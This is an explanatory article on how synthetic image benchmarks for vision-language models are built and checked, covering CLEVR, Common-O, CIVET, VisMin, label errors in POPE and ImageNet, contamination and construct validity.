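# Synthetic image benchmarks for vision models: how to build them, how they are gamed, and what they measure

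## What a synthetic image benchmark is and why people build them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many AI models to compare them. A synthetic image benchmark tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on scenes that its makers composed. Because the makers decide what goes into each picture, they know the right answers without anyone having to label the picture.

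In an invented example, one picture shows a kitchen table with a mug, a rubber duck, a pair of scissors and a sponge. Another shows a shelf with the same mug, the same duck, a candle and a remote control. The question is which objects appear in both pictures, and the options are mug, rubber duck, scissors, candle and stapler. The pictures, question, options and correct answer together make one item. The ground truth is the answer the makers recorded as correct, "mug and rubber duck". The mug and the duck are the targets, the objects to be identified. The scissors, sponge, candle and remote control are distractor objects, which are other objects in the pictures that may mislead a model.

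Scissors, candle and stapler are wrong options. Many papers call these distractors too, which can be confusing because an object in a picture and a word in an answer list serve different purposes. A model that picks "scissors" has probably found them in one picture and failed to check the other, whereas a stapler is in neither picture. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 10,000 items of this kind. Benchmarks that large aren't written by hand. A program called the item generator chooses the objects, places them, and writes the question, the options and the ground truth.

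### Ways of making the pictures

In 3D rendering, a program places digital models of objects in a virtual room, sets the lights and the camera, and computes the picture. Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) did this with chess pieces and playing cards in *BYO-Eval*. They could increase the number of cards, or the blur, while keeping the table, the light and the camera the same, so a drop in score could be traced to what they had changed. Rendering gives control over everything in the scene, but it needs a 3D model of every object, and the result may still not look like a photograph. Computing time is a smaller problem. The kitchen scenes in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) took about ten seconds each on one graphics card, or about 33 hours for all 12,000 (own calculation). Each scene came with an exact outline of every ingredient.

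A cruder method is pasting, in which the program cuts an object out of one picture and puts it into another. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) divided each picture into a nine-by-nine grid and placed a single object in each of the 81 squares in turn. They used drawn shapes first (5,832 pictures), then a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant cut from photographs (243 pictures). Pasting gives exact control over what is where, but the objects cast no proper shadow and stand on nothing. Rizzoli and colleagues preferred plain scenes because, they argue, the shadows, reflections and overlaps in CLEVR, an older benchmark of rendered solids, can interfere with the measurement.

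An image-generation model draws a picture from a written description. The builder can request any scene that words can describe, such as a burning ice cube, but the picture may not match the description. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two match, using requests for coloured circles, squares and triangles that a program could check from the pixels. GPT-Image-2 met every requirement in 98% of the simplest fifth of the tasks and 66% of the most complex fifth. The best model with openly available weights did so in 19% of all tasks.

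So people have to check the output, and they throw much of it away. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated 18,000 image-caption pairs for ContraSense, a benchmark of scenes that defy common sense. Five human checkers reduced these to 4,698 questions. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a model to redraw the pictures in two existing benchmarks so that a different answer became correct. Filtering left 440 of 765 items from one and 478 of 1,500 from the other.

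Staged photographs are similar to synthetic images in that the benchmark's makers arrange the objects themselves and so know what each picture contains. The light and camera are real, but someone has to set up each scene by hand. For a dataset called VISIONS, photographers prepared 165 set-ups in kitchens, offices, churches and other rooms. They photographed each in four versions, with an object that either suited the room or did not, placed on the left or the right. The whole set has 1,136 images. To create the same kind of contrast on a larger scale, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, used an image-generation model to repaint single objects in existing photographs. Their dataset has 18,395 images, including the originals, but the repainting may leave visible traces.

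### Why builders do not simply use natural photographs

A natural photograph shows a scene that nobody arranged for a test, and somebody took it for another purpose. Such photographs are plentiful and look like the world in which people use the models, but they have problems, starting with their labels.

POPE is a widely used test of whether models report objects that are not in an image. It uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", three with the answer yes and three with the answer no. The test's three versions differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people rechecked all 500 photographs and settled each answer by consensus. They found that 9.3% of the recorded "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were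 ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The original annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli, and had overlooked people behind glass. Neuhaus and Hein removed the ambiguous cases, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

They then scored 17 models on the old and the new labels. POPE's main measure is the F1 score, 2PR/(P+R), where P (precision) is the share of a model's yes answers that are right and R (recall) is the share of the objects present that it finds. When models were ranked by their average F1 over the three versions of the test, InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st place to 10th with the new labels, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to 2nd.

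This happened because most of the wrong labels were a yes for an object that was not there. The 26B model answered yes to 54% of the questions, so it often agreed with these labels and was marked correct. The 78B model answered yes to 44%, and each time it correctly denied that the scooter was a motorcycle, POPE counted a miss. On the corrected labels, the 78B model's recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4% with hardly any loss of precision. The first and twelfth models on POPE were only 1.4 points apart, so small changes in their scores were enough to reorder them.

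A later audit, in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), also found wrong or ambiguous labels on nearly one in ten POPE questions, somewhat below the 14 to 15% implied by Neuhaus and Hein's figures (own calculation). In *SpecLook* (2026), a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image gave 234 such answers that were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were for ambiguous questions, and the other 56 were wrong (own calculation).

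ImageNet, the best-known test for image classifiers, has the same problem as POPE. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed things from several categories, although the format allowed only one label per image. These errors also pass into newer test sets that reuse ImageNet's pictures or categories.

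Making a photographic test harder can increase its share of wrong labels. A common method is to keep only the images that current models get wrong, which tends to keep mislabeled images because a correct answer is scored as an error when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied this method to ImageNet with 66 classifiers. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images and 61% of those that every classifier missed.

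Correcting the labels changed the rankings less on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built with this recipe, than on POPE. When Guo rescored models on its ImageNet part with corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by about one point and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. Label errors distort a ranking most when they favour one style of answering, as they did on POPE.

A model may also have seen the test items in training. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that COCO and similar collections are used for both training and testing. A model that remembers an item can answer without looking at the image. Park and colleagues measured how large this effect can get by deliberately training models on the test questions. One of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, went from 62% on the MMStar benchmark to between 78% and 99%, depending on the method and length of training. On the redrawn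 pictures, where the remembered answer was no longer correct, these versions scored between 55% and 71%. The model without this extra training scored 78% on them, so the redrawn pictures were easier than the originals.

Contamination seems milder than this in practice. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models for it, in part by shuffling the answer options, since a model that has memorised an item should do worse when the right answer moves. The paper found signs of leakage in both open and proprietary models, and more in an older benchmark, ScienceQA, than in the newer MMStar. Shuffling lowered scores on ScienceQA's test questions by a few points at most, and by almost nothing for most models.

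New pictures solve this problem until they leak, and an item generator can then produce another batch. Pictures from an image-generation model deserve more suspicion, because the model learned from existing images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) does not assume that either the web pictures or the generated pictures in the benchmark *PriVE-Bench* are unseen or unbiased.

The last complaint is that cues in photographs tend to occur together. In an example from Lin and colleagues, camels stand in deserts, so a model that answers "desert" may have recognised the sand or may only have associated camels with deserts. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) took 50 questions from POPE and changed only the object in each question, keeping the photographs and the correct answers. For a picture of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", which was also present.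 For a picture of a field with a cow, the new question was about a sheep, which was absent. Four models with F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions dropped to between 58 and 61, little better than guessing. GPT-5 dropped from 100 to 61.

Fifty questions is a small sample, and the argument is incomplete because, even in identical photographs, a vehicle at the edge of a ball game may be smaller and harder to spot than the bat. A test that separates the effect of the object from that of its surroundings would put different objects of similar size in the same spot, which Merlo and colleagues roughly did by repainting. Models named the target correctly about 80% of the time when it was the original object or a new one of the same kind, about 50% when it was a different object that also suited the room, and about 40% when it was an object that suited the room less.

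Swapping the object at all therefore lowers accuracy the most, and a poor fit with the scene lowers it by a smaller amount. But when Merlo and colleagues covered the background with visual noise, accuracy on the worst-fitting objects rose, and it rose further with more noise. That is hard to explain unless the room was misleading the models.

### Construct validity and three ways to fail

Composed scenes address these complaints but look different from photographs. *LychSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator for vision research, similarly says that researchers widely use synthetic benchmarks, despite the gap to real images, because they offer control and exact ground truth. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the scores measure.

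In psychology, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or the ability to count objects. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives two classic signs of it. Scores on several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, a counting test that ranks models exactly as a reading test does probably isn't measuring counting.

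Benchmark makers often don't show that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, including some that use images. Nearly every paper had a weakness in its definition of the ability, choice of tasks, scoring or conclusions. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These judgements are partly subjective, and agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect) on a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers read. Still, the figures are low enough that these shortcomings would be common even if the reviewers had judged many papers differently.

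A synthetic benchmark's validity can break down in three places. The first is the recorded answer, which may be wrong. In the mug and duck example, the item generator put the duck on the shelf and recorded it in the ground truth, but the candle completely hides it, so a model that correctly leaves the duck out loses the point.

A model may also use a shortcut, a pattern that lets it answer correctly without the ability being tested. In a hypothetical benchmark where "mug" is a correct option in nine out of ten items, a model could select it every time without comparing any pictures.

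The model may also have the ability only on scenes of this kind. It might find every rendered duck, for example, but miss a real one in a photograph. *RealityBench* (2026), a test built on simulated physical work, offers some encouraging evidence, since its ranking of models on rendered frames carried over to real photographs for three matched questions. But a ranking can stay the same while every score drops, so anyone who needs to know how often a model will be right about photographs still has to test it on photographs.

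## Composing scenes and recording the true answers

The choice of scenes depends on what the builder wants to claim. In the earlier example of the mug and the rubber duck, the claim might be that models can see objects but have trouble comparing two pictures. To test that, the shared objects and their positions must vary from item to item, or a model could learn which answer to expect and where to look. The kinds of object, the light and the camera should stay the same.

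The builder also needs a control condition, a version of the task that removes only the need for the ability being tested. Here the control would show one picture and ask whether the duck is in it. If a model misses the duck in the control, we can't conclude from its failure on the pair of pictures that it is bad at comparing them.

Testing a different claim requires different scenes, even with the same objects. To test whether clutter causes the mistakes, the builder would vary the number of distractor objects while keeping the mug and the duck the same size and in the same place. The control would be the same table without the distractors.

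### How CLEVR turns a list of objects into questions

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) was designed to test reasoning about a picture separately from knowledge of the world, so its scenes contain only plain solids. A model can guess that a lemon is yellow without looking, but a cylinder may be any colour.

A program first creates a scene record listing three to ten objects. Each object has a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (small or large), a material (shiny metal or matte rubber), one of eight colours, and a position on the ground. The shapes, sizes, materials and colours combine to give 96 kinds of object (own calculation). The 3D program Blender then renders the picture from the record, shifting the lights and camera slightly at random.

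*CLEVR Image Generation*, the rendering program's documentation, gives the rules for placing objects. The program adds them one at a time at random positions. Each must be a minimum distance from the centres of all the others, with a minimum gap in the left-right and front-back directions so that there is little doubt which of two objects is further left or further back. If the program finds no free spot after a set number of tries, it clears the scene and starts again.

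The program then checks that every object is visible. It gives each object its own colour, renders the scene without lighting or shading, and counts the pixels of each colour. Every object must show at least 100 pixels. That is 0.13% of a 320 by 240 pixel CLEVR picture (own calculation), so the rule removes hidden objects but may let through some that are hard to make out.

Spatial words were harder to define. Johnson and colleagues found that the meaning of a word like "behind" depends on viewpoint and context as well as on where the objects are. They settled on a geometric rule in which one object is behind another if it is further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. A computer can apply this rule unambiguously. But the rule ignores sideways distance, so a cube at the far left is "behind" a sphere at the far right even if it is only slightly further along that line,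 and few people would describe it that way.

Each question is a small program that runs on the scene record. "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has these steps:

1. Take all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the cylinders.
3. Check that exactly one remains.
4. Find every object behind it.
5. Keep the cubes among those.
6. Check that exactly one remains.
7. Read off its colour.

The colour becomes the ground truth. The program uses the two checks for a single remaining object to drop ill-posed questions. If the scene has two cylinders, for example, "the cylinder" could mean either. The program also drops questions with superfluous parts, such as "behind the cylinder" when the scene has only one cube, because a model can ignore that phrase and still find the right object.

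The wording comes from 90 question families. Each family consists of a program with blanks and about four ways of phrasing it in English. A family can have up to 19 blanks, and most ways of filling them produce bad questions, so trying combinations at random would take too long. Instead, the question generator fills one blank at a time and discards a partial question as soon as the scene record rules it out. For example, if a scene has no spheres, it never generates a question about what is to the left of the sphere.

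In the last step, the program discards some candidate questions so that the answers within each family are roughly balanced. Questions in a family have similar wording, so if "yes" were usually the right answer, a model could learn to answer "yes" from the wording alone. This left 999,968 questions, 853,554 of them distinct, about 100,000 pictures.

To test how well the balancing had worked, Johnson and colleagues trained a network on the questions without the pictures. It got about 12.5% of colour questions right, which is chance level for eight colours, but 42% of questions whose answer is a number. On questions about whether something exists, it got 60% right, where chance is 50%. This is probably because a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so a longer description makes "no" more likely. Numbers were hard to balance because a scene has at most ten objects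 and most questions ask about only some of them.

A model can also answer correctly without carrying out every step of a question. In one CLEVR scene the cylinder is grey and both cubes are brown, so a model asked "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" will correctly say "brown" even if it looks at the wrong cube. Because the questions are programs, Johnson and colleagues could find such cases automatically by removing steps for as long as the answer stayed the same. Every model failed more often as the number of steps in the shortened question increased, but the length of the original question had no clear relation to accuracy.

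They ran the same check on spatial questions. A question about the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere can be answered without comparing their positions if only one purple cube is in the front half of the picture. When they left out such questions, the best network did significantly worse at naming the properties of objects. So part of its apparent skill with spatial relations had come from looking in the correct half of the picture.

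CLEVR also includes a useful control condition. In one version of the dataset, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. A second version swaps these colours between the two shapes, while spheres come in all eight colours in both versions. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on the first version and tested them on both. The best network named the colours of cubes and cylinders with 85% accuracy in the first version and 51% in the second. The networks did about equally well on spheres in both versions, which rules out the possibility that the swapped images were harder overall.

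The generation code is available through Stanford's *CLEVR* page, so anyone can produce fresh pictures and questions.

### Common-O Bench: photographs and renders of household objects

Leading models now do well on CLEVR, and Ross and colleagues wanted scenes closer to everyday life. Their Common-O Bench, which Meta released in November 2025, has 10,586 items, each with a pair of pictures. The pictures are staged photographs in 45% of the items and renders from Unreal Engine, a video game engine, in the rest. Each scene contains three to seven objects from a set of 129.

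Four machine learning researchers took the photographs with their phones. Each chose up to seven objects and a background, such as a blanket or a counter, then added the objects one at a time, taking photographs from several angles after each addition. They then repeated this on another background, adding the objects in a different order and placing them at different angles. Objects could overlap slightly as long as a person would easily recognise all of them. The researchers recorded what each picture contained by hand, so this part of the benchmark still depends on the accuracy of their lists.

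For the renders, a program placed digital models of objects at random in 16 possible positions and rotated them slightly. Four cameras captured each scene. To prevent overlaps, the program rescaled each object to fit within a maximum size while keeping its proportions, so a rubber duck can be as big as a remote control. Objects in the photographs have their real sizes, and this difference could affect comparisons between scores on the two sets. The program made about 400,000 pictures, and Ross and colleagues sampled from these at random to get the number of objects they wanted.

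A harder set, Common-O Complex, has 12,600 items, all rendered, with 8 to 16 objects per scene. If it uses the same 16 positions, the fullest scenes have an object in every position, so increasing the number of objects also removes the gaps between them.

The control condition shows one picture and asks whether a given object is in it. Models did much better on this than on the pairs, and Ross and colleagues conclude that the models can see the objects but struggle to reason across scenes. That may be true, but the two tasks are also scored differently. The control needs one yes-or-no answer, while an item with two pictures counts as correct only if the model picks exactly the right objects from a list, so a mistake in seeing one object can make the whole item wrong.

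An invented item illustrates how much this matters. Suppose it lists seven objects, of which three are in both pictures and four are in only one. Suppose a model judges correctly 80% of the time whether an object is in a picture, makes its errors independently, and always compares the results correctly. It then finds a given shared object with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and correctly leaves out an object that is in only one picture with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. The chance of getting the whole item right is 0.64³ × 0.84⁴, or about 13% (own calculation).

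Llama 4 Scout got 80% on the control and 35% on the pairs. Its errors are probably not independent, since an object that is hard to recognise in one picture is often hard in the other, and real items have different mixes of objects. But the drop doesn't prove that the model has trouble comparing pictures. A better control would show one picture with the same list of options, ask for every object in it, and use the same strict scoring.

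### BYO-Eval and CIVET: what to vary and what to balance

In BYO-Eval, by Arnould and colleagues, a settings file fixes most properties of a Blender scene and usually lets one vary, sometimes two. The program then renders every combination, often with five or ten pictures of each. Counting one to four objects at five levels of blur makes 20 combinations, or 200 pictures at ten each (own calculation). Each additional property that varies multiplies the total, which is a good reason to vary only a few at once.

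This design shows where a model starts to fail. GPT-4.1 counted up to five chess pieces without a mistake. With six to 15 pieces it was off by about one on average, and with more than 15 its errors grew. Increasing the blur evidently made both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout count too many pieces.

Comparisons between two kinds of scene are less clear. Both models counted playing cards less accurately than chess pieces, but the cards lay in separate groups, some in front of the players and some in the middle of the table. Arnould and colleagues suspect that this layout caused the lower accuracy. Testing this would require putting the cards in a grid like the chess pieces, or separating the chess pieces into groups like the cards.

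Even a setting that never changes can cause errors if a model treats it as a more familiar one. On a four-by-four board, Llama 4 Scout kept naming rows and columns that did not exist, probably because it answered as if the board were a normal chessboard. For the counting questions, Arnould and colleagues added a warning that this was not a real chess game.

CIVET, by Rizzoli and colleagues, combines four shapes, six colours and three surface finishes to make 72 objects, and shows each object once in each of the grid's 81 squares. Stars therefore have the same colours, finishes and positions as circles, so none of these can explain why a model recognises one shape better than the other. CIVET also balances the order of the answer options.

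Accuracy depended a good deal on the object's position in the image. LLaVA-NeXT 13B recognised 97% of shapes overall but only 83% and 90% in the two top corners. Its accuracy at telling matte surfaces from glossy ones was 81% near the centre and as low as 45% towards the corners. A benchmark that always put the target in the middle would have greatly overstated this model's accuracy.

Balancing one property can unbalance another. For questions about relative position, Rizzoli and colleagues put a star and a triangle in every possible pair of squares, which gives 6,480 pictures. Of the eight possible answers, four are for objects in the same row or column, such as "directly above", and four are for all other pairs, such as "above left". Only a fifth of the pairs share a row or column, so each of the first four answers is correct for 5% of the pictures and each of the other four for 20% (own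 calculation).

CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with texts, scored 20% on these questions, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing. A model that always answered "above left" would get the same accuracy and the same F1 scores as CLIP, which were 33% for that answer and zero for the other seven (own calculation). Weighting the eight answers equally when averaging accuracy would have put CLIP at chance level.

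### VisMin: checking pictures from an image-generation model

A renderer draws what is in the scene record, but an image-generation model may draw something else. If the builder asks for three cups and the model draws four, the recorded answer is still three. This was a serious problem in 2024, when Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues built *VisMin*, a benchmark of picture pairs. The two pictures in each pair differ in only one respect, which may be an object, a property such as colour, the number of objects, or their position. Each pair comes with two captions, which the model under test has to match to the pictures.

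Each image with a changed object or property began as a photograph from the COCO collection. A language model suggested a small change to the caption, for example from "dog" to "doll". Another model located the dog, and an image-generation model repainted that area as a doll.

Scenes that tested numbers and positions needed more control, because ordinary image-generation models were bad at putting a given number of objects in given places. A language model wrote a caption for the scene and a bounding box for each object, and an image-generation model that accepts such layouts drew the scene. Another model erased objects to change their number. To change their positions, a program cut objects out and an image-generation model blended them in at their new places.

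About 4% of the generated pictures, or one in 24, passed every check (own calculation from the rates below). In the automatic check, a language model wrote questions about what the picture should show, such as whether there was a doll, and the vision-language model LLaVA 7B answered them from the picture. Pictures were rejected if it answered wrongly, and 75% failed. The rest went through four rounds of human checking, each requiring approval from at least four out of five people. The first round asked whether the picture looked natural, the caption made sense, and the two matched. Only 26% passed. The later rounds checked that just one thing had changed in the picture and in the text, and had pass rates of 80%, 84% and 95%.

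Success depended strongly on the kind of change, as the results for two of the questions in the first human round show:

| Kind of change | Picture looks natural | Picture matches caption |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 80% | 89% |
| Object | 64% | 83% |
| Number | 41% | 52% |
| Position | 22% | 65% |

Awal and colleagues made more pictures of the difficult kinds so that enough would be left. The finished benchmark has 2,084 items, including 622 on position and 589 on number. Even so, the position items are still only those that an image-generation model could draw, and these may be simpler than the ones it got wrong.

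The automatic check also removes good pictures that LLaVA misreads, so the benchmark loses some of the pictures that LLaVA finds hard. Awal and colleagues later tested a LLaVA model among others, and the check may have given it an advantage. A checking model from a family that isn't in the test would avoid this, although different models may still find the same pictures hard.

Some errors remained after all of this, and Awal and colleagues mention deformed images and captions that don't match. When people took the finished test, they matched both pictures and both captions correctly in 76% to 86% of items, depending on the kind of change. Wrong recorded answers can't explain the whole shortfall. For changed objects, people scored 83% and GPT-4o scored 93%, which would hardly be possible if 17% of the recorded answers were wrong. People could also answer "both" or "none", which may explain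 part of the shortfall.

Current image-generation models follow descriptions much better than earlier ones, but even GPT-Image-2 gets many complex scenes wrong. Benchmark builders still need to check the pictures, especially when several objects have to be in particular places.

### How a known answer can still be wrong

CLEVR's method of counting each object's pixels in a flat-coloured render would catch objects that are tiny or hidden, such as a rubber duck behind a candle. It also helps to render each object alone to see how much of it the others cover, because a hundred visible pixels may be all of a small ball or just the rim of a large pot.

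The pixel count should use the picture at the size the model receives. Ross and colleagues scaled their pictures down so that the shorter side had 384 pixels. In an invented example, an object covering 100 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 picture would be left with about 13 after this scaling (own calculation). Their own objects were unlikely to become too small, since they took up between 2% and 22% of the picture. A large object can still be unrecognisable. For example, a mug with its handle turned away can look like a plain cup. A pixel count can't detect this, so people have to look at a sample of the pictures and name what they see.

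**Ambiguous relations.** An answer can follow correctly from the builder's rule and still differ from what most people would say. Rizzoli and colleagues labelled the position of a yellow star by dividing the picture into nine equal blocks, from "top left" to "bottom right". They then asked eight people per picture where the star was. People's answers matched the labels only 73% of the time, which was still more often than any model's did.

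Most of the disagreement was about left and right. People divided the picture into top, middle and bottom much as the rule did, but they used "center" only for a narrow strip down the middle and called the rest left or right. A model that learned these words from people would lose points for using them the same way.

Builders can fix this by asking people first and leaving out the cases they disagree about, such as stars near the edge of a block. For "behind", they could require the two objects to be roughly in line with the camera and clearly separated in depth. Or they could state the rule in the question and ask which object is further from the camera.

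VisMin's checks for failed generations are a good example to follow, though they could be improved. Its human checkers saw the caption next to the picture, and someone who has just read "three cups" may not count carefully. It would be safer to ask how many cups there are before showing the recorded answer. Builders should also report the rejection rate for each type of question, as Awal and colleagues did, because a high rate means more errors have probably slipped through.

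**File errors.** A correct answer is no use if it is paired with the wrong image, or if the published files differ from the ones the builders tested. The maintainers of Meta's *Common-O* say on its page that they fixed an upload issue as of March 3, 2026, about four months after the paper appeared. They advise anyone with an earlier copy to get the latest version, but they don't explain there what was wrong.

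The page also lists 10,426 items in the main set and up to eight objects per scene, while the paper gives 10,586 and up to seven. Meta warns that the public set differs slightly from the original and that scores may not match exactly. The paper is also inconsistent about the Complex set, giving three to seven objects in its data sheet and 8 to 16 in the main text. These discrepancies don't mean that the answers are wrong, but anyone who reports a Common-O score should specify the version of the files.

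A short program can find some file errors automatically. The Common-O files list the objects in each picture as well as the correct answer, so the program can find the objects that two pictures share and flag every item where the recorded answer differs. This check won't detect pictures that have been mixed up. To catch those, the item generator can store a digital fingerprint of each picture in its scene record, and a second program can check the pictures against their fingerprints before release.

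*CLEVR Image Generation* explains that each computer can number its pictures from a different starting point, so that no two files have the same name when the results are combined. The rendering program also saves each scene record as it goes, because Blender sometimes crashed during long runs.

All of these checks should end with people answering a random sample of finished items. Ross and colleagues did this with 100 items. At least two of them looked at each item, and agreement was 84%. They expect any errors to come mainly from ambiguity about what an object is, which depends partly on how one names it.

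A sample of 100 answers is enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to measure it precisely. If five of the 100 are wrong, the true share of wrong answers could be from about 2% to 11%. With 25 wrong answers in a sample of 500, the range narrows to about 3% to 7% (own calculation, 95% confidence intervals).

### What 5% wrong answers do to the scores

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the recorded answer is wrong for 50 of them. A model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least 20 of the wrong answers. It may have been trained on them, or it may make the same mistakes as the item generator.

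In the 50 faulty items, the scene record lists an object that is hidden in the picture, like the duck behind the candle. Suppose that, of two ordinary models, Model A names only visible objects and Model B tends to add objects that would fit the scene. Model B will then often name the hidden object by luck.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 sound items | 855 | 836 |
| Agrees with the wrong answer on the 50 faulty items | 5 | 30 |
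| Gives the true answer on the 50 faulty items | 45 | 20 |
| Published score | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| Score with corrected answers | 90.0% | 85.6% |

Model B scores slightly higher, although it is actually more than four points worse. The same thing happened with POPE, where incorrect "yes" labels favoured models that answered "yes" too often.

If both models had agreed with the wrong recorded answers equally often, their order would have stayed the same and the gap between them would only have shrunk a little. In the worst case, one model agrees with all the wrong recorded answers and the other with none. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, this can reverse a lead of up to 5.3 points on the items recorded correctly (0.05 ÷ 0.95, own calculation). A builder who wants to know which of two close models is better can recheck only the items on which the models gave different answers, because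 correcting any other item changes both scores by the same amount.

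## Choosing and naming objects: everyday, unfamiliar, toy and fake items

The recorded answer can be wrong even when a picture shows exactly what the builder intended, because other people would call the object something else. How often this happens depends on both the objects and the names.

Everyday objects such as mugs and scissors are the obvious choice, since nearly everyone gives them the same name. But models have learned which of these objects usually appear together, so a model may report a fork beside a plate even when the image doesn't contain one. Everyday objects are therefore better for testing whether a model can handle ordinary scenes than whether it relies on what the image shows.

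Unfamiliar objects don't bring such expectations. In the 1990s, psychologists designed Greebles to study how people learn to tell similar things apart. Each Greeble is a computer-made figure with a body and a few protruding parts. The NOUN database, also from psychology, has photographs of 64 real but obscure objects and a set of invented names for them.

Models have no ready names for unfamiliar objects. The builder can teach a name by including a picture labelled "dax" and asking whether there is a dax in the scene, or avoid names by including four pictures and asking which of the objects is in the scene. Both formats require more than finding an object the model knows, so the builder should run the same format with everyday objects as a control. Greebles and the NOUN photographs have been online for years and models may have trained on them, so new shapes made in a 3D program are safer.

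Novelty goods such as rubber ducks and toy dinosaurs are a compromise between everyday and unfamiliar objects. Most people can name them, but they rarely appear next to objects such as staplers, so a model can't easily infer them from the rest of the scene. A model might still answer that a rubber duck is yellow without using the image, which a builder can test by using a green one.

### Why so many test objects are toys

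Toys and imitation food are common in test sets because they are cheap, durable and small enough to photograph from many angles under controlled lighting, and because other laboratories can buy the same ones. NORB, a collection of photographs from 2004, shows 50 toys: animals, human figures, planes, trucks and cars. All were painted the same green so that colour would not give away the category, and each was photographed from 162 directions under six kinds of lighting.

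The YCB set, a collection of household objects for testing robot hands, includes plastic fruit because real fruit rots and no two bananas are the same. The later HOPE set consists of 28 toy groceries small enough for a robot to grip.

3D scanning also favours such objects, because scanners handle matte plastic well but have trouble with glass and polished metal. *Digital Twin Catalog* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes scans of 2,000 objects in 40 categories, chosen partly to suit the scanner. Fake fruit, fake food cans, fake ducks and dinosaurs make up 326 of the objects, or about one in six (own calculation).

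Within a closed collection, the names of these objects are unambiguous. Every truck in NORB is a toy, so "truck" can only mean a toy truck. The label becomes ambiguous when someone uses the same object to test a model that has learned ordinary English, in which "truck" usually means a full-size vehicle.

### Can models tell a look-alike from the real thing?

To use a label like "fake duck", a model must be able to tell a real duck from an imitation. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this ability with RoLA, a dataset of about 500 images of real things and 700 of look-alikes in 16 categories, including dogs, scorpions, cars and houses. The look-alikes are toys, statues, drawings and chance patterns that happen to resemble something. The paper tested only one model, a small version of CLIP, which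 dates from 2021.

CLIP turns each picture or text into a list of 512 numbers, and a picture and a text that fit each other get similar lists. Cohen and colleagues compared the list for each image in the dog category with the lists for two texts, "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog", and took the closer text as CLIP's answer. This wording was the best they tried, with an accuracy of 81% over all categories. The worst wordings scored 58% to 59%, about what a model would get by always answering "look-alike" (own calculation).

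Cohen and colleagues then tried to separate real things from look-alikes using only CLIP's lists of numbers for the images, without any text. In each category, they subtracted the average list for real things from the average list for look-alikes. They averaged these differences over 15 categories and used the result to classify images in the sixteenth, with 88% accuracy. Using it to adjust the lists for the two texts raised accuracy to as much as 94%, so CLIP had evidently learned more about the difference than its response to the wording showed.

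These two figures come from the best of several settings, so they are probably a little too high. The method may also have picked up other differences between the two groups of images. For example, a drawing differs from a photograph across the whole image, and people often photograph toys against a plain background. Someone who composes scenes can avoid this by putting the real thing and the look-alike in the same place under the same light.

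Cohen and colleagues used CLIP to search a collection of web images for different categories of object, and had five people judge each result. When the search text was only the category's name, such as "dog", 23% of the top five results were real members of the category. This rose to 54% for text such as "a photo of a dog" and 66% for text such as "a photo of a real dog". Many of the other results were drawings or toys. Models that learn words from the web may therefore use "dog" for these things too.

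*Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2025) tested newer models on physical objects. A camera on a robot arm photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. A program cut each object out of the photos, and eight vision-language models described it in a few words.

CIDEr measures how closely a description matches one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 10. All eight models scored lower on the printed objects than on the real tools. Qwen 2.5 VL, the best on the real tools, dropped from 1.43 to 0.60, and BLIP-2 dropped from 0.94 to 0.13. One model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another described a hexagonal bolt as a firearm.

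Tavella and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on texture and material. That is plausible, but the two sets also contain different kinds of object, with only the hammer, screwdriver and adjustable wrench in both. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts, while the real set has none, and a small nut seen from above might be hard to recognise even if it were steel.

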